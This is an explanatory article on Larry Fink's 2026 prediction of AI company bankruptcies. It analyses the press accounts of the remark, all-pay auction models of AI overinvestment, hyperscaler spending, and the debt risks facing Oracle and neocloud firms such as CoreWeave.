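# Larry Fink's prediction of bankruptcies among large AI companies

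## What Larry Fink said in March 2026

On March 11, 2026, Larry Fink, the chairman and chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, predicted that some artificial intelligence companies would go bankrupt. "I am sure we'll have one or two bankruptcies," he told the Semafor journalist Liz Hoffman onstage in Washington. Semafor reported the remark the next day in *BlackRock CEO Fink predicts AI ‘bankruptcies’* (2026). Fink treated such failures as a normal part of capitalism, and in the same conversation he argued for more spending on AI.

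Twelve days later, in his annual letter published on March 23, he warned that AI could widen the gap between people who own assets and people who live on wages. Unlike his earlier remark about investors who may lose money in the AI boom, this warning concerns people who have no money invested in it.

BlackRock is the world's largest asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money for a fee. Fink said it managed $14 trillion in a January television interview, transcribed in BlackRock's *Q4 Earnings* (2026). By October the figure had reached a record $15.5 trillion, according to International Business Times' *BlackRock Assets Hit a Record $15.5 Trillion. Its Stock is Edging Down* (2026). Fink is one of the firm's eight co-founders, and BlackRock is among the biggest investors in many of the world's largest companies, as the BBC noted in an interview that MyJoyOnline republished. BlackRock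 also invests in AI data centers, so it has a stake in the business he was discussing.

BlackRock and its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners hosted the event in partnership with Semafor (*2026 Infrastructure Summit*, 2026). They invited politicians, executives and union leaders to discuss how to build roughly $10 trillion of American infrastructure, by BlackRock's estimate. BlackRock listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Ruth Porat of Alphabet and Dina Powell McCormick of Meta among the speakers. A month earlier, Witkowski (2026) had reported in *CEOs, lawmakers look to tackle infrastructure ‘bottlenecks’* that BlackRock worried shortages of capital and labor for data centers could weaken the US position in AI. Fink wanted more construction, and his prediction of bankruptcies fits that aim because he was telling possible partners that a few failures would be no reason to stop.

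### His words and the reporters' words

The two main press accounts quote only a few sentences of the interview. Semafor quotes the line about bankruptcies and then a forecast of "some huge successes and a couple failures". The Fortune article *BlackRock’s Larry Fink predicts AI bankruptcies* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) has a slightly fuller version, in which Fink adds, "I'm good with that." One account puts "That's capitalism" before the sentence about failures and the other puts it after, so either he said it twice or someone edited the quotation.

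The rest is the reporters' phrasing, and some of it changes the forecast. In Semafor's sentence, the words "among large AI companies" are outside the quotation marks. They may well be a fair summary of what Hoffman had asked, but neither article prints her question. Fink's answer was bold if she had asked about the largest AI companies, but close to a truism if she had asked about AI companies in general.

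Quiroz-Gutierrez called the bankruptcies "inevitable" and added "at least" to "one or two". "Inevitable" is close in meaning to "I am sure", but "at least" removes the upper limit of two.

The worst confusion came from a comment by Semafor. Fink had repeated a remark by the unnamed head of a very large technology company, who said he could not risk coming third in the AI race. Semafor added its own observation that someone will have to come third, fourth and fifth, and that these stragglers have raised large sums of equity and debt, "now oozing through the financial system". Cross Entropy, a website for people who build AI companies, attributes both the ranking and the remark about debt to Fink. It uses the ranking to infer that he meant Oracle and the chip-renting company CoreWeave, among others, and advises founders about fund-raising on that basis. Fink did not rank any companies, and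 by Semafor's account his view of the stragglers was reassuring, because their advertising and other businesses earned enough to keep shareholders happy.

Other retellings also add or change details. According to *The Reckoning* (2026), an article on an AI news site, Fink foresaw bankruptcies "driven by excessive debt", although neither Semafor nor Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him giving a cause. *WEF Investment Lens* places the remark in Davos, Switzerland, in mid-March, but the World Economic Forum held its 2026 annual meeting there in January.

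### Earlier versions of the remark

The Davos mistake is understandable because Fink had said much the same thing there. On January 21, in a panel conversation with Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, he predicted "big failures" but denied that AI was in a bubble, as Business Chief's *Why did Blackrock CEO Larry Fink Open Davos with a Warning?* (2026) reported. He also told Bloomberg TV that he expected "some big failures" but saw no bubble, according to ThinkAdvisor. A bubble here means prices so far above what a business can earn that they must eventually collapse. In Fink's view, individual companies can fail while the investment as a whole still pays off.

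Fink had also made an early version of the annual letter's argument in his opening speech at Davos. He said the early gains from AI were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure, and asked what would happen to everyone else (Fortune, 2026).

Fink had already used the word "bankruptcies" in a CNBC interview the week before Davos. In March he added a number and the word "sure". In the CNBC interview, host Jim Cramer asked whether demand for infrastructure was softening. Fink said no, denied that there was a bubble, and added, "We'll have some classic bankruptcies and some extraordinary winners." He said the biggest technology companies might misjudge demand for a quarter or even a couple of years, but he did not think they would over five.

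Fink denied that AI was a bubble both before and after the summit, so anyone who cites his March remark as a warning that the AI boom will collapse is misreading him. In a conversation with the Indian industrialist Mukesh Ambani in Mumbai, he said the greatest risk was that investment would stop and China would win, according to The Free Press Journal. *Larry Fink Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns* (Jain, 2026) also covers that conversation. He rejected the idea of a bubble again in the BBC interview later in March. In May he told a panel at the Milken conference, an annual gathering of investors, "This is not an AI bubble" (Axios, *CEOs at Milken*, 2026).

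### Which companies he could have meant

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run computing on the largest scale and have other profitable businesses. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are the usual examples, and some lists add Oracle. An AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, mainly develops and sells its own AI models. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, Nebius or Nscale, is a young company that mainly rents out AI chips and often borrows to buy them.

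All of them depend on capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a forecast by the advisory firm Evercore ISI that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would reach $650 billion over the next 12 months, up from $380 billion in 2025.

In his published remarks, Fink talked mostly about hyperscalers. He praised the competition among "five hyperscalers, six hyperscalers, and a new entrant" to have the best model, and joked that their return on equity, the yearly profit they make on their shareholders' money, was better than BlackRock's. Companies that profitable seem unlikely to go bankrupt, although Evercore warned that some of them might soon spend more cash than they bring in. If Fink was being consistent, the failures he expected would have to come mainly from the AI labs and the neoclouds, which have no advertising business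 to fall back on. He did not say so in either account, and he may have had no particular kind of company in mind.

### Insolvency, Chapter 11 and failure without a filing

In everyday speech, a bankrupt company is one that has run out of money. Lawyers call the financial condition insolvency and the court procedure bankruptcy. A company is insolvent if it can't pay its debts when they are due or if it owes more than its assets are worth, and it can be insolvent by one test but not the other. Suppose a neocloud owns chips worth $10 billion and owes $8 billion. It is still insolvent if a $500 million payment is due on Friday, it has $200 million in the bank, and nobody will lend it the difference.

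Bankruptcy in the legal sense begins with a court filing. Large American companies mostly file under Chapter 11, which stops lenders and suppliers from collecting old debts while the company reorganizes or sells itself. The managers normally keep running the business. They either propose a plan, which creditors vote on and a judge must approve, or sell the business under the court's supervision. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as the chips, are paid first from the sale of those assets. Shareholders are paid last and often get nothing. Under Chapter 7, a trustee instead shuts the company down and sells what remains.

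A company can survive a Chapter 11 filing, as several big American airlines have. US law does not require a company to be insolvent before it files.

A company can also fail without filing for bankruptcy. It may find a buyer before its cash runs out. Investors may lose most of their money in the sale, but if the buyer pays the debts or takes them over, creditors have no reason to go to court. Alternatively, lenders may agree privately to wait longer for repayment or to accept shares in place of debt.

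AI companies have another way to avoid bankruptcy, because much of their value lies in a small number of researchers. A larger company can hire those researchers and license the models without buying the rest of the business. Microsoft did roughly this in March 2024, when it hired two of the founders and most of the staff of the AI lab Inflection and paid for a license. Inflection's original plan had failed, or at least ended, but the company did not go bankrupt and continued under new management as a different sort of business.

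A hyperscaler that failed in AI could write off tens of billions of dollars of data centers and badly disappoint its shareholders, but still go on selling advertising or software.

### A strict and a loose reading

Fink named no company and gave no date. He did not say how large a company had to be for its bankruptcy to count, and he used "bankruptcies" and "failures" interchangeably. Testing the prediction requires filling in these details, and there are two reasonable ways to do so.

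On a strict reading, the prediction comes true if one or two large AI companies file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 or Chapter 7, or enter the equivalent procedure abroad (Nscale, for instance, is British). The rest of the conversation suggests that a company is "large" if it competes to have the best model, or builds computing capacity for companies that do, and spends billions of dollars a year on it. The hyperscalers, the leading labs and the biggest neoclouds meet this standard, but a startup with a popular app does not. On this reading, Fink would be wrong if there were no bankruptcies, and also if there were five.

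Fink gave no clear deadline for the bankruptcies. The closest he came was in January, when he said he trusted the hyperscalers to judge demand correctly over the next five years, which would run to early 2031. He was talking about demand, not bankruptcies, so early 2031 is a convenient date rather than one he committed to.

On a loose reading, the prediction comes true if one or two AI companies that investors know by name fail within the same period, whether or not they file for bankruptcy. A filing by a mid-sized company would count, as would a rescue sale at a heavy loss or a deal in which a rival hires the staff and licenses the models. Investors have funded so many AI startups that it would be surprising if there were no such failures, so a forecaster deserves hardly any credit for predicting them.

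Fink's choice of words gives some support to both readings. He said "bankruptcies" in January and again in March, and as the head of an asset manager he knows what the term means. But he also said he was sure, which would be strange if he meant that a company spending billions a year will end up in court, though not if he meant only that some companies will fail. Semafor's word "large" supports the strict reading if it reflects what Hoffman asked. Fink probably had big companies in mind and wasn't thinking about the legal form. If so, the rescue sale of a major lab would fulfill his prediction, but the bankruptcy of a minor one would not.

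## Why AI companies may knowingly overinvest

The head of a hyperscaler told Fink that he could not risk coming third in the AI race. According to Semafor, the executive also conceded that he might be "overinvesting in the short run".

Companies usually defend heavy spending by saying it will pay off. This executive acknowledged that it might not, but planned to keep spending because falling behind would be worse. Economists have a standard model of contests in which such seemingly reckless spending can be reasonable.

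### A contest in which the losers pay too

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, but only the highest bidder gets the prize. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out how bidders should behave when they all know what the prize is worth to each of them, and listed research races among the applications. For AI companies, the bids are spending on chips, data centers and research, and the prize is the profit that the leader will earn.

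Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion and five equally capable firms want it. None of them can settle on a fixed budget. If one firm were known to be spending $300 billion, a rival would spend slightly more and the $300 billion would be wasted. The firms could keep outbidding each other up to $1 trillion, but at that point winning would bring no profit and most of them would do better to spend nothing. Once most had dropped out, a small bid could win again. Each firm therefore chooses its budget at random, with particular probabilities, so that its rivals can't predict it.

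The pattern follows from a short calculation. Suppose n firms compete for a prize worth V dollars, and G(x) is the probability that any one rival spends less than x dollars. A firm that spends x beats all its rivals with probability G(x)^(n−1), so its expected profit is V × G(x)^(n−1) − x. Every budget the firm is willing to choose must give the same expected profit, because otherwise the firm would drop the worse ones. Spending nothing gives zero profit, so all these budgets must give zero expected profit. Therefore G(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)), and the average budget is V/n.

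With five firms and a $1 trillion prize, each firm therefore spends $200 billion on average, and their total expected spending is $1 trillion, equal to the value of the prize. But a firm spends less than $63 billion half the time, and more than $500 billion about one time in six. The biggest spender wins, spending $556 billion on average and making an average profit of $444 billion. The four losers spend an average of $111 billion each, or $444 billion in total, and get nothing.

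So no firm is foolish to enter, since it breaks even on average, but together the firms can expect to spend as much as the prize is worth. Four of the five will regret entering. A sixth firm would not raise the expected total, because each firm would spend less on average. Baye and colleagues also found solutions in which some of the equal firms stay out, but the expected total is the same. Real people may do worse, since volunteers who play the game in laboratories often spend more in total than the prize is worth.

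A newer model, from *Search Contests* (2026), comes closer to how AI labs work. Each competitor pays for one attempt after another and enters its best result. If each attempt is a training run costing $2 billion, each of the five firms makes about 100 runs and again spends $200 billion. If a run cost $1 billion, each firm would make twice as many and spend the same amount.

Some companies lose in both models, but none goes bankrupt, because the models leave out debt. A loser goes bankrupt only if it has borrowed more than it can repay from other income, savings and new investment. Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). If Amazon stopped investing, that cash could cover an average loser's $111 billion loss in about eight months. A company that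 had borrowed the same sum and had no other business would have no such income to repay it.

### Is there only one prize?

The executive said "third", not "second", so he apparently thought that second place was worth having, though in a strict all-pay auction the runner-up loses everything too. The number of prizes affects which firms can expect a profit. If the firms are unequal and there is one prize, only the strongest can. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* explains that several of the strongest can expect a profit if there are several identical prizes.

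If every firm values a single prize differently, only the two strongest should compete for it. Suppose the prize is worth $1.2 trillion to the strongest firm, $1 trillion to the second and less to the others, because stronger firms would make better use of it. The strongest can then expect a profit of $200 billion, the second can expect to break even, and the rest do best to stay out. At least four hyperscalers are spending heavily, so either they believe they are about equally strong or they expect more than one of them to do well.

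There is good evidence that even the third-largest company can do very well in cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet. Google has long ranked third, behind Amazon and Microsoft. Yet in the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, and it kept 36.2% of that, about $11 billion, as profit, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, made $17.8 billion in the same quarter.

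AI models may turn out differently, because a customer can switch models more easily than it can move all its data. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects there to be six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, and most companies to use several of them, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of Amazon's October earnings call. Jassy has an interest in this forecast, since Amazon sells access to many companies' models. If he is right, each leading developer may be able to win customers without outspending the others. But the developers of eight equally good models might also compete on price until none of them earns much. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that high development costs instead favor a few big suppliers.

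Being third also looks less final than the executive feared, since a company that was behind in 2025 could get back into the race a year later. Gerut (2026) noted in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, to the public only in October 2026. Catching up was expensive, though, as Meta's capital expenditure for 2026 will be about $140 billion.

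Finally, firms in the auction can't recover their bids, whereas a losing AI company still owns its data centers and can use them for something else or rent them out. This makes overinvestment worse. If every firm could recover half of what it spends, each dollar of bidding would cost 50 cents, and the five firms would together spend $2 trillion pursuing the same $1 trillion prize. How much they could recover depends on what they bought. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Alphabet said that 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% on data centers, whose parts last from seven to 40 years. Most of the investment therefore has to earn its return quickly. If demand disappoints, a company that tries to rent out its spare chips will also find its rivals trying to do the same.

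### What the companies have spent

Evercore's March forecast of $650 billion in 12 months was too low. By October, the four largest spenders planned outlays of $720 billion to $740 billion for calendar year 2026, and their spending was still rising. Fitzgerald collected the companies' plans, and the quarterly figure for Microsoft comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

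| Company | Spent, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

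The quarterly total was 84% higher than a year earlier, but not all of it went on AI. Amazon's figure also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's plan was $5 billion lower than in July only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies together will likely spend $1 trillion that year. Gerut quotes Melissa Otto of the research service Visible Alpha, who put the whole industry's spending at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026, and expected $1.2 trillion in 2027.

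These figures look like bidding in an auction, but they don't prove that the companies are reacting to each other. All four would also raise their plans if they saw the same strong demand from customers. The companies do have to commit money before they know how the competition will turn out. Sam Altman told the March summit that with infrastructure "you have to commit so far in advance", according to BlackRock. Alphabet, for example, had promised by the end of September to make $924 billion of future purchases, and had a further $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun.

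Capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has outgrown the cash from their operations. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter equaled 121% of its operating cash flow.

### Will demand catch up?

Fink accepts that the companies may build too much for a while, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he told the summit, "The long-term demand will catch up." He went further in a July CNBC interview, transcribed as *BlackRock CEO Larry Fink* (2026), saying that demand for computing already exceeded supply and that he was worried about an inability to build fast enough, not about a bubble.

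The results from the autumn of 2026 support him. If the hyperscalers were overinvesting in March, it had not yet left them with idle machines. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's sales had grown 39.3% in a year, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and that AWS had $578 billion of unfulfilled orders. Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and Jassy said customers were "gobbling it up". Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Intel also said that a lack of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

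Full data centers are not necessarily profitable, however. Suppose that the four companies divide their roughly $730 billion for 2026 as Alphabet does, and that the buildings last 20 years on average. The servers then lose about $79 billion of their value each year and the buildings about $13 billion. The companies would have to recover that $92 billion a year from customers, before paying for electricity and staff or giving investors any return. AWS and Google Cloud together were selling at an annual rate about $114 billion higher than a year before, so revenue is growing on the scale required, even without counting Microsoft. But the $92 billion covers only the purchases made in 2026. Another $1 trillion in 2027 would add about $126 billion a year, and revenue would have to grow further to cover it. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If it does, Amazon may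 well earn enough to cover its spending.

Today's demand for computing should be discounted somewhat because the sellers fund some of it. Cloud companies have invested in AI labs that must then buy computing from them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how the cloud companies gain twice, from these sales and from the rising value of their shares in the labs. Microsoft has such a tie to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to Anthropic. Amazon's profits in the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic. The labs have real customers of their own, but part of the demand would disappear if investors stopped funding the labs.

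A shortage also shows only that demand exceeds supply at today's prices, and some sellers of AI charge too little to make money. Meta says that Muse must use computing more than ten times as efficiently before it can be profitable, and expects to achieve that within a year. On Amazon's Bedrock, a service that offers many companies' models, the amount of text processed grew almost 17-fold in a year, while spending by the largest American companies grew nearly sevenfold. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of customers, but it suggests that usage is growing much faster than revenue.

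Fink gave no date for "long-term," and servers have a limited useful life. Demand that arrives in 2033 will be too late for machines bought in 2026, even if the buildings are still useful. He said in July that the supply of memory chips might take three or four years to catch up with demand. If the wider shortage of computing ended then too, the servers of 2026 would have only two or three years left, and their owners would have to rent them out in a much less favorable market. Internet traffic eventually filled the fiber-optic cables of the 1990s, but only after many of the companies that laid them had gone bankrupt.

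### Overinvestment without a bubble

Many investors think the problem is worse than a mismatch in timing. Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the investment firm GMO, is among those who call the AI boom a bubble, ThinkAdvisor noted in its report on Fink's appearance at Davos.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, split the price of an asset into what its future earnings are worth today and whatever is left over. The leftover part is a bubble if people pay it only because they expect to sell to someone else for more. To keep such buyers interested, it has to grow as fast as their money would elsewhere, and it collapses when they stop believing that it will. Nobody can observe what the future earnings are worth today, so a high price may mean that investors are carried away or that they are right to expect large profits.

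Wang and Chen reviewed the evidence as of May 2026 and concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas. They were most suspicious of private AI labs with high valuations, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data center projects. In some parts of the industry, investment had grown faster than the revenue from it, but the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure had high profits to support their share prices. That conclusion fits Fink's views better than Grantham's. Several companies in the weaker areas could fail without bringing down the hyperscalers' earnings.

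In the all-pay auction, every firm values the prize correctly, and none hopes to resell it to someone who will overpay. There is no bubble, yet the firms together spend as much as the prize is worth, and most of them lose money. Fink can therefore consistently predict bankruptcies and deny that there is a bubble, though he could still be wrong about the bubble. If investors overestimate the prize, the firms will together spend more than it is worth.

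Investors were having doubts by the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, a loss of about $500 billion, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Slower growth in its search business was one reason. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, attributed the fall to investors' worry about how Alphabet would pay for its spending, not to a lack of customers.

### The argument from China

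Fink also argues that investing too little would be worse than investing too much. He said at the summit, much as he had in Mumbai, that he worried more about the United States "losing to China" than about companies spending too much. In July he said that China was building 100 gigawatts of nuclear power and nearly as much solar, while some American states were proposing to halt new data centers, which frightened him.

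Fink is thinking of the country's position, whereas the executive was thinking of the company's. Spending that ruins a company's shareholders can still benefit the country, because the data centers stay where they are and the engineers find other jobs. If leadership in AI has great military or economic value that no company can collect as profit, then companies left to themselves would invest too little for the country's good, and some private overinvestment would be a cheap way to make up the difference.

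Investment figures give little sign that the United States is about to lose the AI race for lack of spending. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) puts American private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion, nearly 12 times China's. Wang and Chen cite a figure of $285.9 billion for 2025. The 2024 ratio probably exaggerates the American lead, since it leaves out government money. The same paper lists an $8 billion national AI fund in China, an $11 billion fund at a Chinese state bank, and a three-year, $52 billion plan by the technology company Alibaba.

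The paper objects mainly to the idea of a race. Each side builds because the other is building, even where the immediate purpose is unclear, and leaves other people to bear the environmental harm and financial costs. This is the same all-pay auction, with countries as the bidders. If China responds to American spending by spending more, both may end up poorer and in the same relative position. Fink could answer that this is no reason for one side to stop alone. The same is true in the auction, where a bidder that drops out alone loses the prize to the other.

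Fink's electricity example supports a narrower policy than the one he draws from it. If a shortage of electricity is holding America back, the country needs power stations and transmission lines more than it needs a fifth hyperscaler bidding for the same chips. Building more data centers can even get in the way of other projects. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* points out that the electricity, land, engineers and public subsidies that go to data centers are not available for anything else. Ireland's utility regulator now requires new data centers to provide generating or storage capacity to match their demand. This raises the cost of each data center, but it makes the builders pay for some of the power supply that Fink says is missing.

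## How AI companies are financed and how they could run out of money

A company's risk of bankruptcy from overinvestment can depend as much on when its debts are due as on how large they are. Hyperscalers, neoclouds, AI labs and makers of AI applications get cash from different sources and owe it on different terms, so the same fall in demand would hurt some much sooner than others.

### Hyperscalers

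Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta long paid for their data centers with cash from advertising, software and online shopping. Capital expenditure now exceeds operating cash flow at three of the four, and those three cover the difference with savings and, increasingly, debt. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) still describes all four as paying with cash from their other businesses.

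Large AI companies borrow mostly by selling corporate bonds. A bond's buyer lends the company a fixed sum, collects interest every year and gets the whole sum back at the end, perhaps ten or thirty years later. These bonds are usually unsecured, so the lenders have no claim on any particular building or chip and rely on the company's overall profits. Five large technology companies issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years.

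A hyperscaler can also borrow through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and carries its debt. Meta did this in October 2025 for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, which was to cost about $27 billion. Funds of the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the vehicle, and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the site and can end the leases after four years, but if it leaves early it may have to compensate the owners for part of any fall in the site's value. Meta therefore keeps much of the risk, even though the vehicle owes the debt.

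Blue Owl is known for private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or through public bond markets. Private lenders can tailor a loan to an unusual project, and they charge for doing so. They also tend to keep their loans, so outsiders often can't use a market price to tell when one goes bad.

Bankruptcy by 2031 seems implausible for any of these four companies. Their bonds fall due over decades. If investors stopped buying new ones, the companies could build less, although existing purchase commitments would limit how quickly they could cut back. Investors have become somewhat more nervous about them. An indicator of Meta's credit risk reached a record in the autumn after the company raised its spending plan, according to a headline alongside KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, a Reuters report. Even at that record,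 Meta's credit risk could still be very low.

### Oracle

Oracle is the hyperscaler for which bankruptcy is a serious question. Its software business is profitable but much smaller than the businesses the other four can fall back on, and Oracle is building data centers on a similar scale. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts its debt at $135 billion and its binding leases and equipment purchases at another $300 billion. Customers have promised Oracle $664 billion of future revenue, about 45% of it from OpenAI.

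Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. In July, S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, because its $250 billion of data center spending was using up its cash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Anything lower is called junk, or high-yield. Many insurers and pension funds have rules against holding junk bonds, so another cut could push some of Oracle's lenders to sell its bonds when it needed new lenders.

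Traders already treat Oracle as a worse risk than its credit rating implies. In a credit default swap, one investor pays another a yearly fee for insurance against a company failing to pay its debts. On December 4, the yearly fee for five-year insurance on Oracle's debt reached a record 384.87 basis points, or 3.85% of the amount insured, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Insuring $10 million of the debt therefore cost about $385,000 a year. A year earlier, it cost less than $60,000, according to Dubitsky.

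The fee implies a rough probability of default. Traders commonly assume that lenders to a failed company recover 40% of their money, so the seller of the insurance would lose 60 cents on each dollar insured. At a yearly fee of 3.85%, the seller breaks even if the chance of default is 3.85 ÷ 0.6, or 6.4% a year, which is about 27% over five years. The same calculation with the previous year's fee gives at most 5%. The true chance is probably below 27%, because sellers want to be paid for bearing the risk as well as for their expected losses. Still, this is the closest thing to a market forecast of the kind of bankruptcy Fink predicted, and it covers nearly the same period.

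Most of the worry is about OpenAI. Its contract with Oracle, which became public in September 2025, was for about $300 billion over roughly five years, or $60 billion a year on average. In November 2026, OpenAI's total revenue was running at $50 billion a year. Oracle has to build the data centers before OpenAI pays for them, and if OpenAI needed less, Oracle would still have to pay its leases and lenders. When news came out on December 4 that OpenAI had missed its revenue goal, Oracle's shares fell 7.8%, and the yield on its 2031 bonds (the yearly return to someone who buys them at the current price) reached 8.47%. Oracle doesn't pay that rate on bonds it has already sold, but if new lenders asked for it, each additional $10 billion of borrowing would cost Oracle almost $850 million a year.

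Dubitsky thinks that Oracle's balance sheet is "constructed to fail" without a small miracle, and that its rating should be about six notches lower. He was warning of a downgrade in December 2025 and has been right about the direction. He also points to an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data center in New Mexico that has traded at 90 cents on the dollar. But market prices suggest less danger than he describes. Traders usually call a loan distressed only below about 80 cents, and even the record price of default insurance implies that Oracle will more likely than not pay its debts for the next five years.

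### How a neocloud could fail

Neoclouds raise some money from shareholders and borrow most of the rest, often in loans secured on their chips. If a neocloud stops paying, its lenders can take the chips and sell them.

For example, a neocloud might buy $10 billion of chips with $2 billion from its shareholders and an $8 billion loan at 10% interest, repaid in five equal yearly payments. Each payment on a loan of P dollars at interest rate r over n years is P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n), so the neocloud would owe $8 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−5), or about $2.11 billion a year.

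Lenders watch the debt service coverage ratio, which is cash from operations divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. Suppose the neocloud earns $3.2 billion a year in rent and spends $0.8 billion on electricity, staff and space. It has $2.4 billion left to pay $2.11 billion in interest and principal, a ratio of 1.14. If rental prices fall by 20%, revenue drops to $2.56 billion but the costs stay the same. That leaves $1.76 billion and lowers the ratio to 0.83, which is below 1, so cash from operations no longer covers the debt payments.

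The neocloud is now about $350 million a year short, so $500 million in the bank would last it around 17 months. Even a fall of just over 9%, instead of 20%, would have brought the ratio down to 1. Many loan agreements set a minimum ratio somewhat above 1, so a company can break the terms of its loan, and give its lenders the right to demand early repayment, before it misses a payment.

Neoclouds usually protect themselves against falling rents with take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. If Microsoft had signed such a contract for all five years at a fixed price, a fall in market rents would not reduce the neocloud's revenue. That revenue would then depend on whether the customer could pay and whether the neocloud could deliver on time, because the customer normally owes little until the machines are running.

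Falling chip values cause a separate problem. The table compares the loan with two guesses at the chips' resale value, in billions of dollars.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips, losing value evenly over six years | Chips, losing 35% of their value each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

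If the chips lose value evenly, the lenders could always get their money back by selling them. But if a better chip comes out and the old ones lose 35% of their value a year, the neocloud owes more than the chips are worth after one year. This does no harm as long as rent keeps coming in and the loan runs its full five years, but it is a serious problem if the neocloud has to refinance by replacing the old loan with a new one. At the end of the second year, a lender willing to lend 80% of the chips' value would offer $3.4 billion, and the neocloud would have to find the other $1.9 billion elsewhere.

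Some loans make refinancing unavoidable, even if the borrower's coverage ratio was high the year before. Suppose the neocloud had instead borrowed the $8 billion for two years, paying only interest until the end. In the first year it would owe $0.8 billion and its coverage ratio would be a comfortable 3. In the second year it would owe $8.8 billion, its ratio would fall to 0.27, and it would have to refinance.

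### CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale

Rental prices for AI chips were rising in 2026. According to Global Data Center Hub, CoreWeave's managers said that prices had gone up by about 25% across its products in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, and that older chips were renting for 30% to 50% more than in the spring. In the example, a 25% rise would lift the coverage ratio from 1.14 to 1.52. The managers' remarks are weaker evidence than a price index, but they count against the assumption that AI chips become nearly worthless in two or three years. However, the managers were describing a shortage, and CoreWeave credited part of its better margin to short-term contracts, whose prices can fall as fast as they rose.

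CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, and customers had signed contracts for another $132.5 billion. It still lost $709 million, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. The main reason was interest of $846 million on about $46.9 billion of debt. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out pay in shares, was $379 million. The company's forecasts imply a smaller gap between interest and adjusted operating income in the fourth quarter, with roughly $1.1 billion of interest and $800 million of income.

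Comparing operating income with interest doesn't give a coverage ratio, because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, an allowance for machines wearing out that uses no cash, and interest excludes the principal that CoreWeave must repay. Operations brought in $1.975 billion in cash, but customers had paid $2.127 billion in advance for services CoreWeave had yet to provide. Without those advances, cash flow from operations would have been slightly negative. However, unpaid customer bills also grew by $1.741 billion during the quarter, and CoreWeave will receive that cash if the customers pay.

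None of this came close to covering the $9.4 billion CoreWeave spent on equipment. It has to keep raising outside money, and the terms now depend heavily on the collateral it can offer. It was discussing a loan tied to customers' contracts at 7% to 7.5%, about half what its junk bonds were yielding. Its finance chief said that with bond yields that high, the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027. CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months.

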